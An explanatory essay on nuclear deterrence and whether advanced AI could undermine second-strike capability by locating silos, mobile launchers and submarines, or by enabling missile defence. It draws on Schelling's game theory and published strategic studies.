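# Mutual deterrence among states armed with advanced AI

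## What is nuclear deterrence, and why would advanced AI disturb it?

Nuclear deterrence means dissuading other states from attacking by threatening nuclear retaliation. The United States and the Soviet Union relied on it through the Cold War, and nuclear-armed states still do. If a state is sure to strike back after any attack, its enemies have little reason to attack it.

Advanced AI could upset this arrangement in two ways. It might let one state find, block or disable another's nuclear forces, and so take away the other's power to retaliate. A state that feared this might attack a rival's AI project before the project produced that ability.

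Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches humans at most cognitive tasks. Superintelligence is AI that is vastly better than humans at nearly all of them. A world is multipolar when several states of comparable strength hold power, rather than just one or two.

### Punishment, denial and the second strike

A state can deter an attack by denial or by punishment. Denial means making the attack likely to fail, for example by fortifying a border. Punishment means threatening harm that would outweigh the attacker's gains, such as the destruction of its cities. Either way, McCallion (2025) points out in *Grand strategy*, the adversary has to believe that the state has both the capability and the will to act. Between the large nuclear powers, deterrence relies mostly on punishment, because neither side can protect its cities from an all-out attack.

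A threat of punishment is empty if the attack would destroy the weapons needed to carry it out. Strategists therefore care less about how many weapons a state owns than about how many would survive. Second-strike capability is the ability to absorb a nuclear attack and still retaliate with unacceptable damage. A disarming first strike is an attack that destroys or disables so much of a rival's nuclear force that the rival cannot retaliate effectively. When each side has a second-strike capability, striking first is suicidal. This condition is called mutual assured destruction, or MAD. *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale, 2026) dates MAD's restraining effect to the late 1950s. Nuclear powers have since spent heavily on making their weapons more likely to survive an attack, by placing them in submarines, on trucks and in hardened silos.

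In *The Strategy of Conflict*, the economist Thomas Schelling (1960) used a Western gunfight to explain why the ability to survive an attack and retaliate matters more than equal strength. The revolver let either man kill the other but did not ensure that both would die, so drawing first gave a large advantage. If each man could count on living long enough to shoot back accurately, neither would gain by drawing first, and neither would have much reason to fear that the other might.

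Schelling accepted some odd conclusions that follow from this. A missile submarine that nobody can find is reassuring even when it belongs to the enemy, because an enemy who is sure his submarines will survive has no reason to fire in a hurry. Large arsenals can also be safer than small ones. Suppose each attacking missile has an even chance of destroying one missile on the ground, and a state needs 100 survivors to deter. If the state starts with 200 missiles, the attacker needs just over 200 to bring it below 100. If it starts with 400, the attacker needs more than 800, since one shot at each missile would still leave about 200. With 800, the attacker needs more than 2,400. Disarmament that cut both sides to a few dozen missiles could therefore make a surprise attack more tempting.

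### Why vulnerable weapons make for haste

Preemptive and preventive attacks are easy to confuse. A state attacks preemptively to stop a strike that it believes is imminent. A preventive attack responds to an expected shift in power. The rival poses no great danger this year but is expected to in, say, five years, and the attacker would rather fight now than later.

Schelling modelled the preemptive motive as a game in which each state either strikes or waits. If both wait, there is peace and each gets 1. If only one strikes, it gets 0.5 and its victim gets −0.5. The attacker gets less than 1 because even a successful nuclear war is worse than peace. If both strike at once, each gets 0. In each cell below, State A's payoff comes first.

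| | State B strikes | State B waits |
|---|---|---|
| **State A strikes** | 0, 0 | 0.5, −0.5 |
| **State A waits** | −0.5, 0.5 | 1, 1 |

If B waits, A does better to wait as well (1 against 0.5). If B strikes, A does better to have struck too (0 against −0.5). So A's choice turns on how likely it thinks a strike by B is, whether from madness, accident or a misreading of B's interests. Call that probability P. Write h for the value of a successful surprise attack, here 0.5, and −h for the victim's loss. Then:

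- striking is worth (1 − P) × h;
- waiting is worth (1 − P) − P × h;
- waiting is the better choice as long as P is less than 1 − h.

When h is 0.5, A should wait as long as it thinks the chance that B will strike is below one half. If the weapons on both sides become easier to destroy, a surprise attack comes closer to outright victory and h might rise to 0.9. A will then strike if it thinks the chance of an attack by B is above one in ten. If h passes 1, A strikes even if it doesn't suspect B at all. B reasons the same way, and both end up with 0 when they could have had 1. Secure forces lower h. If each side's weapons are certain to survive, a lone strike ends in the same ruin as a simultaneous exchange, so h falls to 0 and A should wait unless it is certain that B will attack.

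Contrary to military instinct, Schelling concluded that a state can gain by visibly reducing its own ability to attack by surprise, or even by paying to improve its enemy's warning system, if that keeps the enemy from panicking.

He had set out to find a spiral in which each side's fear feeds the other's until one attacks. He found no such spiral between rational sides that know the odds. The original danger is either large enough to justify a strike or it isn't, and fear of the other side's fear adds nothing. The spiral does occur when the two sides depend on imperfect warning systems. A government that grows more afraid will demand less evidence before it launches, which makes a false alarm more likely to start a war. Its rival then has more to fear and may also demand less evidence.

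The payoffs are invented, and no leader knows P, but the direction of the effect carries over to real crises. Anything that makes a surprise attack more rewarding lowers the level of suspicion at which attacking starts to look prudent.

### Resolve counts for more than strength

Once both sides can retaliate, extra weapons add less bargaining power than one might expect. A deliberate all-out attack would be suicidal, so neither side can believably threaten one over an ordinary quarrel. A state can instead take steps that raise the chance of events slipping out of control, such as sending troops to a place where somebody may shoot at them. Schelling called this "the threat that leaves something to chance". The threat is believable because governments under pressure do not fully control what they do next, and their rivals know it. The side that will tolerate more of the shared risk has the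 advantage, and that is often the side that cares more about the matter in dispute.

West Berlin was the standard case, a city deep inside East Germany that Western forces could not have held against a determined assault. In *Book Review Roundtable*, a retrospective on the political scientist Robert Jervis's 1989 book *The Meaning of the Nuclear Revolution*, the historian Francis Gavin describes a memo on the Berlin crisis that Schelling wrote for President Kennedy in 1961. Schelling advised that any nuclear use should aim to show resolve and make Moscow fear general war, and that destroying the target was incidental. Gavin judges that only the nuclear threat made it possible to defend the city.

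Jervis argued in *The Political Effects of Nuclear Weapons* (1988) that because any clash might escalate, a state cannot safely use a local military advantage to push a nuclear rival out of places where the rival has deep interests. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace gave a current example in a 2026 interview on the 80,000 Hours podcast. The American economy is roughly 15 times the size of Russia's and American conventional forces are far stronger, yet the United States has limited leverage over Russia on any issue for which Russia would run nuclear risks.

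Nuclear deterrence does not extend to lower-stakes conflicts. If both sides are confident that nobody will start a nuclear war, they may feel freer to fight smaller ones, which scholars call the stability-instability paradox. Jervis listed conflicts that nuclear weapons had failed to prevent, including China's attack on Vietnam, a Soviet ally, and the border fighting between China and the Soviet Union. Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, add Russia's invasion of Ukraine. The United States could not credibly threaten a nuclear strike over the invasion because the stakes for Americans did not justify risking Russian nuclear retaliation. The side with better conventional forces can usually expect to win such proxy wars.

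The political scientist Matthew Kroenig argues that nuclear superiority does matter, because states with inferior arsenals start fewer challenges and back down more often. *Disentangling from Nuclear Superiority-Brinkmanship Theory* faults him for measuring superiority by raw stockpile size, and Preble and Ruiz (2026), in *Why Strategic Superiority (Still) Doesn't Matter*, argue against a new American bid for superiority. If Jervis is right, an AI lead changes little between nuclear powers until it puts retaliation in doubt, whereas on Kroenig's view a lead would win concessions even if it only left the rival with fewer weapons after a first strike. Stockpile counts are weak evidence for either view because they reveal little about which side could disarm the other.

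Governments have seldom behaved as though they believed Jervis. Nina Tannenwald, writing in Gavin's roundtable, observes that Jervis's theory should have led them to keep small retaliatory arsenals and forgo missile defences. Instead, the United States has long planned to destroy enemy weapons in a war, and in 2002 it left the treaty that limited missile defences. Jervis's answer was that leaders still thought in prenuclear ways that no longer made sense. He may well be right, but leaders who have spent decades trying to escape vulnerability are unlikely to turn down a new tool for doing so. Governments also differ in what they mean by deterrence. *Waltzing into uncertainty* (Zatsepina, 2026) describes a Russian version that continues through peace and war and relies much more on coercion than Western theory does.

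### How AI enters, and what sets the stakes

Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official who joined Winter-Levy in the interview with 80,000 Hours, names three ways to undermine a second strike. A state could destroy the rival's whole arsenal, disable the networks that carry the order to launch, or build missile defences good enough to stop whatever missiles survived. AI might help with any of them. Schelling's missile arithmetic shows how much an attacker could gain from better tracking and accuracy. In his example, the defender has 800 missiles and needs 100 left to retaliate. An attacker with even odds on each shot would need more than 2,400 missiles to leave it with fewer than that. If better tracking and accuracy raised those odds to nine in ten, 800 shots would leave the defender with about 80.

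A state that foresaw this could act first. Pimpale considers how a nuclear power lagging in AI could respond. It could build more weapons, seek a treaty, or attack the rival's AI effort by disrupting its supply chain or sabotaging its training runs. Such attacks would work only if they came before the leader had trained the systems that mattered. The motive would be preventive, since the state would be acting against a future shift in power rather than an imminent strike. Perry World House's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* notes that some strategists see a rival nearing superintelligence as grounds for a preventive attack, and that the mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM) proposal is meant to turn this danger into a stable standoff.

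How much a state should risk to stop a rival's AI project depends on what it would lose if the project succeeded, and that depends largely on whether its nuclear forces would still deter attack. Goldstein and Salib consider both cases. If retaliation stays certain, the winner of the race to AGI does not rule the world. The winner could prevail in proxy wars almost at will, and if the United States came second, it probably could not keep China from expanding in the South China Sea, but it could still deter an invasion of its own territory. If AGI breaks deterrence, one state might dictate terms to all the others, and the danger is grave whoever builds it first, because the states about to lose their deterrent would take desperate measures to keep it.

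In the first case, attacking a nuclear-armed rival's data centres is a bad choice for most governments, because it risks nuclear war to avoid a serious but survivable loss of influence. In the second, the rival's project amounts to slow preparation for a disarming strike, so a preventive attack becomes much easier to justify.

Even a secure arsenal protects a state only against losses for which it would credibly go to nuclear war. A rival with a large AI lead could take allies, markets and disputed waters one at a time, with no single step serious enough to justify nuclear war. The arsenal would still limit what the rival could take, but the lagging state might lose a great deal before that limit was reached.

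Governments' beliefs about AI could also do damage well before AI was able to undermine deterrence. Pimpale expects that doubt about their deterrent would be enough to make governments enlarge their arsenals, shorten the time for decisions, rely more on launching at the first warning and target the rival's AI and chip industries. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* concludes that a state is less likely to automate its nuclear forces in dangerous ways the more confidence it has in its second strike. A government that trusts its submarines to survive an attack can wait for people to check an alarm before acting on it.

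## Could AI find and destroy all of a rival's nuclear weapons?

How far a state can trust its second strike depends largely on where it keeps its weapons. Missiles in silos are easy to find but hard to destroy, while missiles on trucks or in submarines are hard to find but easy to destroy once found. The United States uses silos and submarines, Russia and China also use trucks, and Britain uses only submarines. To escape retaliation, an attacker would have to defeat all of its rival's methods of basing weapons at nearly the same moment, before the surviving crews could fire.

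### Silos

A silo is an underground shaft, reinforced to withstand anything short of a near-direct hit. Its location is no secret. *Stalking the Secure Second Strike* (Long and Green, 2014) shows that the United States could find military targets in the Soviet Union, although in the 1950s most analysts at the RAND Corporation, the think tank that produced much of early nuclear strategy, assumed the country was too vast and closed. American officers debriefed more than 300,000 people who had come back from the Soviet Union after the Second World War, including prisoners of war and German scientists, and used their accounts to map military sites. From 1960, satellites photographed the whole country. Soviet forces became much harder to destroy over the following decade because the Soviet Union hardened its silos, built more launchers and cut its launch time from hours to minutes.

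The political scientists Lieber and Press (2017) argue in *The New Era of Counterforce* that hardening protects weapons less than it once did, because computers have made missiles far more accurate. Accuracy matters more than explosive power because the distance at which a warhead can destroy a silo grows only with the cube root of its yield. An explosion eight times larger merely doubles that distance. If R is that distance and C is the miss distance that half of all shots stay within, the chance that one shot destroys the silo is 1 − (½)^k, where k = (R/C)². The illustrative figures below are for a 300-kiloton warhead assumed to destroy a silo from up to 200 metres away.

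| Yield | Destroys a silo within | Typical miss | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 kilotons | 200 m | 200 m | 50% |
| 300 kilotons | 200 m | 100 m | 94% |
| 37.5 kilotons | 100 m | 100 m | 50% |
| 0.3 kilotons | 20 m | 10 m | 94% |

A weapon a thousand times smaller does as well as the large one if its typical miss shrinks from 100 metres to 10.

Cold War missiles were so inaccurate that planners gave them warheads of hundreds of kilotons, and the fallout from an attack on silos would have killed millions of people. If the typical miss fell to a few metres, an attacker could use very small warheads that produce little fallout. Pimpale estimates that such a strike would kill tens of thousands of people. Lieber and Press (2016) had already questioned whether nuclear use must mean mass slaughter for every pair of rivals. A lower death toll would weaken one of the restraints on a leader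 considering an attack. But Pimpale's estimate covers only a successful strike, and a single submarine firing back could kill millions.

Even a highly accurate attack can leave some of a rival's missiles intact. *Russian nuclear weapons 2025* (Kristensen 2025) lists 34 of Russia's heavy SS-18 missiles, with ten warheads each. If one shot has a 94% chance of destroying a silo and the shots succeed or fail independently, an attacker firing once at each silo has only an 11% chance of destroying all 34. On average, two missiles survive, with 20 warheads. Firing twice at each silo raises the chance of destroying them all to about 88%. These figures assume that none of the attacker's missiles fail on the way.

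The defender can also launch before the warheads arrive. Pimpale writes that silos have the fastest reaction time of any nuclear force and the communications that are hardest to disrupt. A land-based missile takes roughly half an hour to fly between the United States and Russia or China. A missile fired on a flatter path from a submarine near the coast could cover 2,000 kilometres in about ten minutes, leaving very little time for a decision. AI might add to the pressure through cyberattacks on warning systems, but it isn't needed to locate silos, and most of the gain in missile accuracy came before modern AI. The more likely danger is that a state that relies on silos will plan to fire at the first alarm to avoid losing them.

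### Road-mobile launchers

Lieber and Press believe that better sensors are making nuclear weapons harder to hide, much as more accurate weapons have made hardening less effective. Critics who wrote to the American Physical Society replied that the two had not shown that seekers would win, because they had never compared what hiders and seekers could do. Trucks carrying nuclear missiles are a good test of this dispute because both hiders and seekers have obvious options.

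A mobile missile launcher can hide in tunnels or under bridges and netting, and its crew can move it in short bursts at night or under thick cloud. The attacker has to follow every launcher at once, deep inside enemy territory. Winter-Levy told 80,000 Hours that the United States probably already collects more relevant data from satellites, aircraft and intercepted signals than its analysts can process. Image-recognition software could go through it much faster. Training pictures are easy to get because China parades its launchers through Beijing.

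Most unclassified models assume that the attacker would bombard the whole area where a launcher might be. It would not need an exact position, so AI would help mainly by shrinking that area. Suppose a launcher can drive at 50 kilometres an hour in any direction, and one nuclear warhead destroys any launcher within 4 kilometres. If the last sighting is an hour old when the warheads land, the launcher could be anywhere in a circle of about 7,850 square kilometres, and covering it would take roughly 160 warheads. Two warheads might be enough if the sighting is six minutes old.

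However, the launcher keeps moving while the missile is in flight. Even if the attacker knows the launcher's exact position at the moment of firing, the launcher can get up to 25 kilometres away during a half-hour flight, and the attacker needs about 40 warheads to cover the area it could have reached. A ten-minute flight reduces that to about five. Doubling the launcher's speed quadruples the area for any flight time, which is why Winter-Levy counts faster driving among the defender's cheap options. Real launchers mostly keep to roads, which limits where they can go, and an attacker able to redirect warheads in flight would need far fewer of them.

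Radar satellites are the obvious way to keep sightings of launchers up to date, because radar works at night and through cloud. MacDonald's 2021 MIT doctoral thesis, *Hide and Seek*, simulated constellations of these satellites, estimated how uncertain an attacker would be about each launcher's position, and planned model attacks on a large and a smaller nuclear power. In the simulations, tracking the launchers took 50 or more satellites, depending on conditions, and cost a few hundred billion dollars. Several countermeasures that defenders already had or could buy cheaply would defeat the system.

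In *Tracking Mobile Missiles from Space* (2023), MacDonald extended the analysis to several kinds of sensor working together. He faulted earlier studies for assuming that crews would operate their launchers badly, and found that simple changes in operations could keep the launchers safe today. A state can drape netting over stretches of road so that satellites lose track of launchers passing under it. It can also build decoys that look and move like launchers, giving the attacker more vehicles to follow and perhaps to strike. In a crisis, it could destroy or blind satellites and move its launchers through the gaps in coverage, although its rival might take that as the start of a war. Image recognition can also be fooled. Researchers have made cars invisible to detection software by putting printed patterns on their roofs.

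This assumes that the launchers have left their bases. Pimpale points out in *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?* that Russia and China keep them in garrisons in peacetime, so tracking matters only once the defender is on alert. A surprise attack would find many launchers at known locations. A state can correct this by keeping more of them on the road, but that wears down the vehicles and increases the risk of accidents.

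There is some historical evidence for each side. American pilots had great difficulty finding Iraq's Scud missile launchers in 1991, and scholars have relied on that episode ever since. Long and Green think it has misled them, because the United States invested heavily in intercepting signals and other ways of tracking Soviet mobile missiles, and did better than outside experts believed. CSIS's *Is the Hunt Back On?* draws on recent attacks on strategic forces to argue that China's launchers are significantly less survivable than policymakers might expect. MacDonald's finding is about what a competent defender could do. It is harder to judge from outside whether China or Russia would do it in time, and their present habit of parking the launchers is a reason to doubt it.

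### Submarines

Missile submarines are the hardest targets for an attacker to find. Seawater blocks radar almost completely, and American missile submarines patrol tens of millions of square kilometres of ocean. Modern nuclear submarines are also so quiet that a British and a French one collided in the Atlantic in 2009. A single submarine can carry up to 200 warheads, so missing even one could be ruinous for the attacker.

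Winter-Levy described how AI might expose submarines. Software would combine faint signals from thousands of sensors. Some would pick up sound, others would measure the slight disturbance a steel hull makes in the earth's magnetic field, and radar satellites would detect traces of a wake on the surface. Underwater drones would patrol continuously and investigate possible detections.

Each of these signals has limits, and *Undersea nuclear forces* (Stefanick, 2025) gives the most detailed public account of them. A magnetic sensor can detect a submarine from about one kilometre away. Some researchers claim that quantum sensors could extend this to six, but a magnetic field weakens with the cube of distance, so six times the range requires about 216 times the sensitivity. A sensor that sensitive would also be easier to fool with decoys. Radar can sometimes detect the wake of a submarine moving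 fast near the surface, but the chance drops sharply if the submarine goes slow and deep or the wind is high. Speed also affects how far away a submarine can be heard. In Chinese modelling of American listening arrays in the Miyako Strait, a passage into the Pacific near Okinawa, an array towed behind a ship could hear a fast submarine from as far as 49 kilometres away, but a slow one from no more than 6.

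Making sensors more sensitive creates false alarms. If a system checks ten million one-square-kilometre patches of sea and wrongly reports a submarine in one of every 100,000, each sweep adds 100 false submarines to perhaps ten real ones. The software then starts joining unrelated alarms into plausible tracks. Stefanick notes that if false alarms are dense enough, tracking can fail even with unlimited computing power. Combining independent sensors is a remedy, because a wave that resembles a submarine's wake is unlikely to have a magnetic field too, but it is hard to get a magnetic sensor within a kilometre of every suspicious wave.

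Stefanick also calculated how long a search would take. He assumed that ten US attack submarines were hunting five Russian or Chinese missile submarines, each patrolling its own zone of 600,000 square kilometres. He made the hunt unrealistically easy by assuming that the Americans knew the zones, detected everything within 10 kilometres, had no false alarms and met no resistance. Two submarines searching a zone together at 10 kilometres an hour would sweep it once in about 63 days. But a target can move into water already searched, so the chance of finding it within t days is roughly 1 − e^(−t/63), which never quite reaches certainty. The hunters have about a 10% chance of finding all five within 60 days and a 77% chance within 180 days.

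In this calculation, better AI would mainly lengthen the detection range. Doubling the range to 20 kilometres would raise the chance of finding all five within 60 days from about 10% to 45%. Even with a tenfold improvement, to 100 kilometres, the hunters would need about a month to be 95% confident of having found all five, and they would have to keep following the ones they found first while they searched for the rest. The American fleet would be much harder to find, since its patrol areas are about ten times larger.

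Underwater drones could in principle help track submarines. Pimpale sees autonomy as the main obstacle and considers AI research well suited to removing it. Stefanick worries more about energy and communication. A drone following a submarine must eventually hand over to another, and because the submarine's route isn't known in advance, replacements must be waiting throughout the area. If drones can signal one another over 10 kilometres, they have to be spaced 10 kilometres apart. Covering 10 million square kilometres of ocean would then take about 100,000 drones, plus many more in transit or under repair. Better batteries would not reduce the number waiting at sea, because that depends on signalling range. Even 10 kilometres is optimistic, because a signal that carried that far would be loud enough for the submarine to hear.

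Many of the same technologies help the defender, often before they help the attacker. Russia and China keep their missile submarines in protected waters near home, known as bastions, where they can lay sensors and mines, recharge drones and use loud sonar without fear of revealing themselves. A submarine that suspects it is being followed can lead its pursuer past a line of friendly sensors. The defender can also use decoys, such as a recording of a submarine played through an underwater loudspeaker. A Russian design bureau has advertised a drone, the Surrogat, that imitates a submarine over a range of 1,400 kilometres. AI trained on local sounds would work best in waters the defender knows well, and it could also make the decoys more convincing. Stefanick expects missile submarines to remain reliable for the next 20 years and beyond.

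Long and Green's history shows that experts have been too confident before that submarines could stay hidden. During the Cold War the United States laid a network of seabed microphones called SOSUS, which used a layer of the ocean where sound travels for hundreds of miles with little loss. Soviet missile submarines had to pass between Greenland, Iceland and Britain to get within range of American targets. SOSUS detected them there and directed quiet American attack submarines towards them. In some cases the American submarines followed them for the whole patrol, and if they lost contact, SOSUS and patrol aircraft could often find the Soviet submarine again. In 1970 alone, American submarines collided at least three times with Soviet ones they were trailing. Experts at the time, including the physicist Richard Garwin, thought fleet-wide trailing could not last. David Jeremiah, a former commander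 of the US Pacific Fleet, later said the Navy could "do a body count and know exactly where they were".

That advantage came from noisy Soviet submarines as well as American skill, and Stefanick thinks the United States is very unlikely to regain it. Russia's newest submarines are nearly as quiet as American ones, and China's are improving. The US Navy had 96 attack submarines in the Atlantic and Pacific in 1985 and 50 in total in 2022, and in a war over Taiwan it would need many of them for other missions. Long and Green's evidence shows that a fleet can for years be far more exposed than its owner or the experts realise, though they do not claim that an American first strike would have succeeded.

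Recent forecasts disagree sharply about whether missile submarines will remain hard to find. *Seeing Through "Transparent Oceans"* (Sanchez, 2026) finds that of the technologies usually put forward, only AI applied to passive sonar would improve detection, and only gradually. *Assessing the SSBN Detection Capabilities of Emerging Technologies*, also by Sanchez, explains that quantum and advanced acoustic sensors do not address what limits detection, and that detecting submarines from space or by laser would take advances far beyond anything now plausible. An article from City St George's, a university in London, predicts that the oceans may become transparent to sensors by the 2030s. Asia Times reports Chinese claims of a system that would cut a submarine's chance of survival to 5%. It also reports a caution from two analysts at the Royal United Services Institute in London that this would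 need layers of connected sensors and, presumably, a great deal of data on how the target submarines sound. Climate change may make the sea harder to search, as *Climate Change and Military Power* (2024) finds that warming water shortens acoustic detection ranges in most of the areas modelled.

The argument that the oceans will soon become transparent depends on combining sensors that each perform poorly against a slow, deep submarine. Stefanick and Sanchez have the stronger argument, at least for sensors anyone can now describe.

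### Cheap engineering against cheap countermeasures

Pimpale's case rests on AI making military hardware cheaper, rather than on AI improving sonar analysis. He expects AI to do engineering work so cheaply that, by the mid-2030s, the country leading in AI could build this hardware for about a tenth of today's cost. In his view, the obstacles to a disarming first strike have always been expense rather than physical impossibility, and the United States, for example, could never afford to cover the oceans with satellites and drones.

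He uses the cost-exchange ratio, which is what one side must spend to cancel each dollar the other side spends on weapons. A defender can normally add a missile or a submarine for much less than the attacker must spend to neutralise it. If AI cuts only the attacker's costs, neutralising a weapon can become cheaper than adding one, and the defender then loses ground with every weapon it adds.

Pimpale supports the forecast with the financial accounts of two rocket companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace. Research and development makes up 28% to 48% of their spending, and administration and sales another 21% to 22%. Nearly all of this is desk work that AI might take over. The remaining 31% to 51% is the cost of producing what they sell, which includes skilled desk work, welding, assembly and purchased parts. Parts may get cheaper as well. A star tracker, which a satellite uses to work out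 which way it is pointing, can cost over $100,000 even though its components may cost only a few thousand, because the manufacturer spreads the cost of design and testing over very few units.

These figures support a large saving, but probably not a tenfold one. If AI eliminated all spending on research, administration and sales, total costs would fall by a factor of two to three. If it also halved production costs, the total would fall by a factor of roughly four to six. A tenfold saving would also require suppliers' prices to fall steeply or robots to take over much of the physical work, which Pimpale does not assume. He expects bigger savings on defence projects, where paperwork and security clearances add to costs.

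Even with the full saving, an attacker hunting launchers and submarines could still run into limits that money does not remove. The saving would cut the cost of MacDonald's radar constellation from a few hundred billion dollars to a few tens of billions, which a superpower could easily afford. But the defender's netting and decoys cost little, and cheaper satellites would not penetrate netting any better. The 100,000 drones in Stefanick's calculation might also become affordable, but submarine crews could still hear them signalling. Pimpale suggests that lasers on satellites could detect even a stationary submarine down to 200 metres, but acknowledges that they need clear weather, and clouds cover the Taiwan Strait 50% to nearly 80% of the time.

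Winter-Levy and Lalwani think the ability to launch a second strike will probably survive, mainly because they expect defenders to respond. Many defensive measures require no advanced AI, and a state whose survival depends on its missiles has a strong reason to take them. Pimpale imagines an attacker with a lead so large that it can carry out several huge projects before its rival catches up. Much of their disagreement is therefore about speed. If AI compressed decades of weapons development into a year or two, a defender might not have time to build new submarines, but it could still put up netting and send its launchers out of their garrisons.

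It also matters whether the defender can see the attacker preparing. Stefanick expects any ocean-scale surveillance system to be conspicuous long before it works, which gives the defender time to prepare jamming and decoys. A software upgrade to existing sensors would give much less warning, and the one area where Sanchez expects AI to help, sonar processing, could be improved through such an upgrade. The gain would probably be modest, but the defender might not find out about it.

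Neither Stefanick nor Sanchez can rule out a method of detection that nobody has thought of. Both treat AI chiefly as a way to process sensor data, whereas Pimpale has in mind AI that does research in physics and engineering. Winter-Levy set this possibility aside as too hard to reason about in advance. It is the best remaining argument that submarines could become vulnerable within a decade or two, but it doesn't include a mechanism that anyone can check.

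### Ten submarines

Suppose a state has ten missile submarines at sea, and an attacker has a 90% chance of finding and destroying each one. If success or failure against one submarine doesn't change the odds against the others, the chance of destroying all ten is 0.9^10, or about 35%, which leaves about a 65% chance that at least one survives.

| Chance of destroying each submarine | Chance of destroying all ten |
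|---|---|
| 80% | 11% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 95% | 60% |
| 99% | 90% |
| 99.5% | 95% |

To be 95% sure of destroying all ten submarines, the attacker needs about a 99.5% chance against each. That still leaves a one-in-twenty risk that at least one survives, with up to 200 warheads, and the attacker also has to destroy the silos and trucks. An attacker with good missile defences could tolerate a few survivors, which is why Pimpale's scheme also depends on cheap interceptors.

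Independence is a reasonable assumption when chance decides each hunt separately, as in Stefanick's search with pairs of attack submarines. The assumption fails if AI discovers a single method that exposes every submarine at once. Suppose there is a 90% chance that such a method works and the attacker destroys all ten submarines, and a 10% chance that it fails and the attacker destroys none. Each submarine's chance of being destroyed is still 90%, and the average number of survivors is still one, but the chance of losing the whole fleet rises from 35% under independence to 90%.

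Relying on a single method also makes the attacker far more likely to face the entire fleet. The chance that all ten submarines survive is one in ten billion if the hunts are independent, but one in ten if they all use the same method. A defender that finds one countermeasure to that method, such as a change of depth or speed, can cause this failure deliberately by ordering every captain to use it.

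Building more submarines of the same kind is a good defence if an attacker has to hunt each one independently. If a state has 20 submarines instead of ten, an attacker with a 90% chance of destroying each one has only a 12% chance of destroying them all. But extra submarines add almost no protection against a method that finds every submarine. A state worried about that kind of breakthrough would be safer spreading its warheads across silos, trucks and submarines, since a discovery about wakes or hull noise would not help anyone find a truck under a bridge. Britain lacks this protection because all its nuclear weapons are on submarines.

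## Could AI block retaliation through missile defence or attacks on command systems?

A state that strikes first does not need to destroy every enemy weapon if it can shoot down the missiles fired in retaliation, or keep the launch order from reaching their crews. The United States has worked on missile defence for about 70 years, with little success against long-range missiles. Blocking the order means attacking the rival's nuclear command and control (the sensors, command posts and communications that leaders use to detect an attack and order nuclear use). Outsiders know much less about how well such an attack would work than they do about missile defence, because governments keep these systems secret.

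### Detecting, tracking and hitting a warhead

A missile defence system has to detect a launch, track the missile, distinguish its warheads from other objects flying beside them, and steer an interceptor into each warhead. Lalwani told 80,000 Hours that in an attack from Russia or China, it might have to do this for hundreds of missiles, travelling at 20 times the speed of sound, in under 30 minutes.

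The best time to hit a missile is while its engines are burning, because it gives off a bright plume and all its warheads are still on board. The American Physical Society's *Strategic Ballistic Missile Defense* (2025) puts this boost phase at three to five minutes. Detecting the launch and deciding to fire take up some of that time, and Lamb and Grego's *Golden Dome* (2025) estimates that an interceptor would have only about 100 to 200 seconds to reach the missile. The interceptor would therefore have to start close by, which in practice means in orbit for missiles launched deep inside Russia or China.

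After the boost phase, the warheads coast through space, for 20 to 30 minutes on a flight from North Korea to the United States. This gives the defence more time, but it also has to deal with decoys. A light balloon in a vacuum follows the same path as a heavy warhead, so the missile can release many objects that look alike to radar. The United States has 44 ground-based interceptors meant for this phase. Lamb and Grego write that they have not proved reliable even in carefully scripted tests, and that nobody has solved how to tell warheads from decoys. Once the warheads re-enter the atmosphere, air resistance strips away the lightest decoys, but less than a minute remains and the interceptors must already be close to the target.

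Israel's Iron Dome is a poor guide to whether missile defence could block nuclear retaliation. It reportedly stops 80% to 90% of the rockets it engages, but those rockets are slow, have a short range and carry small explosive charges. In 2024, with time to prepare, Israel and its allies stopped 70% to 80% of the medium-range missiles that Iran fired. Israel could withstand the missiles that got through because they carried conventional explosives, but a single nuclear warhead over a large American city could kill a million people.

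### Fifty surviving warheads

Suppose a successful first strike leaves the victim able to fire back with only 50 warheads. If the attacker's defences have a 90% chance of stopping each one, five get through on average. The chance that none gets through is 0.9^50, or about 0.5%. To be 95% sure of stopping them all, the attacker would need about a 99.9% chance of stopping each warhead.

Firing several interceptors at each warhead is the obvious remedy. The figures below assume that each shot has a 90% chance of success, independent of the other shots.

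| Shots at each warhead | Interceptors needed | Warheads getting through, on average | Chance that none gets through |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 5 | 0.5% |
| 2 | 100 | 0.5 | 61% |
| 3 | 150 | 0.05 | 95% |

Firing three interceptors at each warhead would be enough if their failures were independent, but many would not be. Extra shots make up for faulty motors and near misses, but do little when a decoy fools the tracking software. The software might mistake a warhead for a balloon, in which case no interceptor is fired at it, or mistake a balloon for a warhead and send all three interceptors after it.

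### What AI might improve, and the ways round a shield

Winter-Levy thinks AI could help with most of the steps in missile defence. Better software could predict a missile's path and shorten the time between detecting a launch and firing an interceptor. Machine learning could combine readings from several sensors to separate warheads from decoys, and AI-assisted materials research might produce lighter, more agile interceptors.

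AI would help missile defence most by separating warheads from decoys, but this is also the task for which it has the least training data. The software needs reliable data on how a rival's decoys look in flight, which the rival has strong reason to hide. Winter-Levy adds that a state could corrupt the data by staging misleading missile tests for the other side to record. AI can also improve decoys. Perry World House cites Edward Geist's argument that AI may do more for military deception than for detection, and so help deterrence survive.

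A retaliating state can also overwhelm missile defences or avoid them. It can launch many missiles at once from unexpected directions, or attack the defence's radars and satellites. Hypersonic weapons manoeuvre in flight, which makes their paths hard to predict. Cruise missiles fly low, and short-range missiles fired from ships near the coast leave hardly any time to react. Russia is developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo that could supposedly travel thousands of miles. Even a perfect missile defence would not stop a torpedo or a bomb smuggled into a port.

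Lamb and Grego (2026), in *Golden Dome Is Technologically and Financially Infeasible*, see no prospect for the foreseeable future of stopping a major Russian or Chinese missile attack. That strong conclusion applies to an undamaged arsenal. A state that had struck first would face what strategists call a ragged retaliation, launched by scattered surviving forces whose commanders might be unable to coordinate a salvo. Some experts want a smaller American defence aimed at attacks of about that size. Even so, Lamb and Grego note that one Russian submarine could fire 16 missiles with about 100 warheads, ten of which would arrive if 90% were intercepted. They do not expect the existing ground-based system, even with planned improvements, to cope reliably with more than a few missiles carrying simple decoys in the next 15 years. The American Physical Society study reached a similar verdict, but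 Lamb and Grego also led that study, so it is not independent support.

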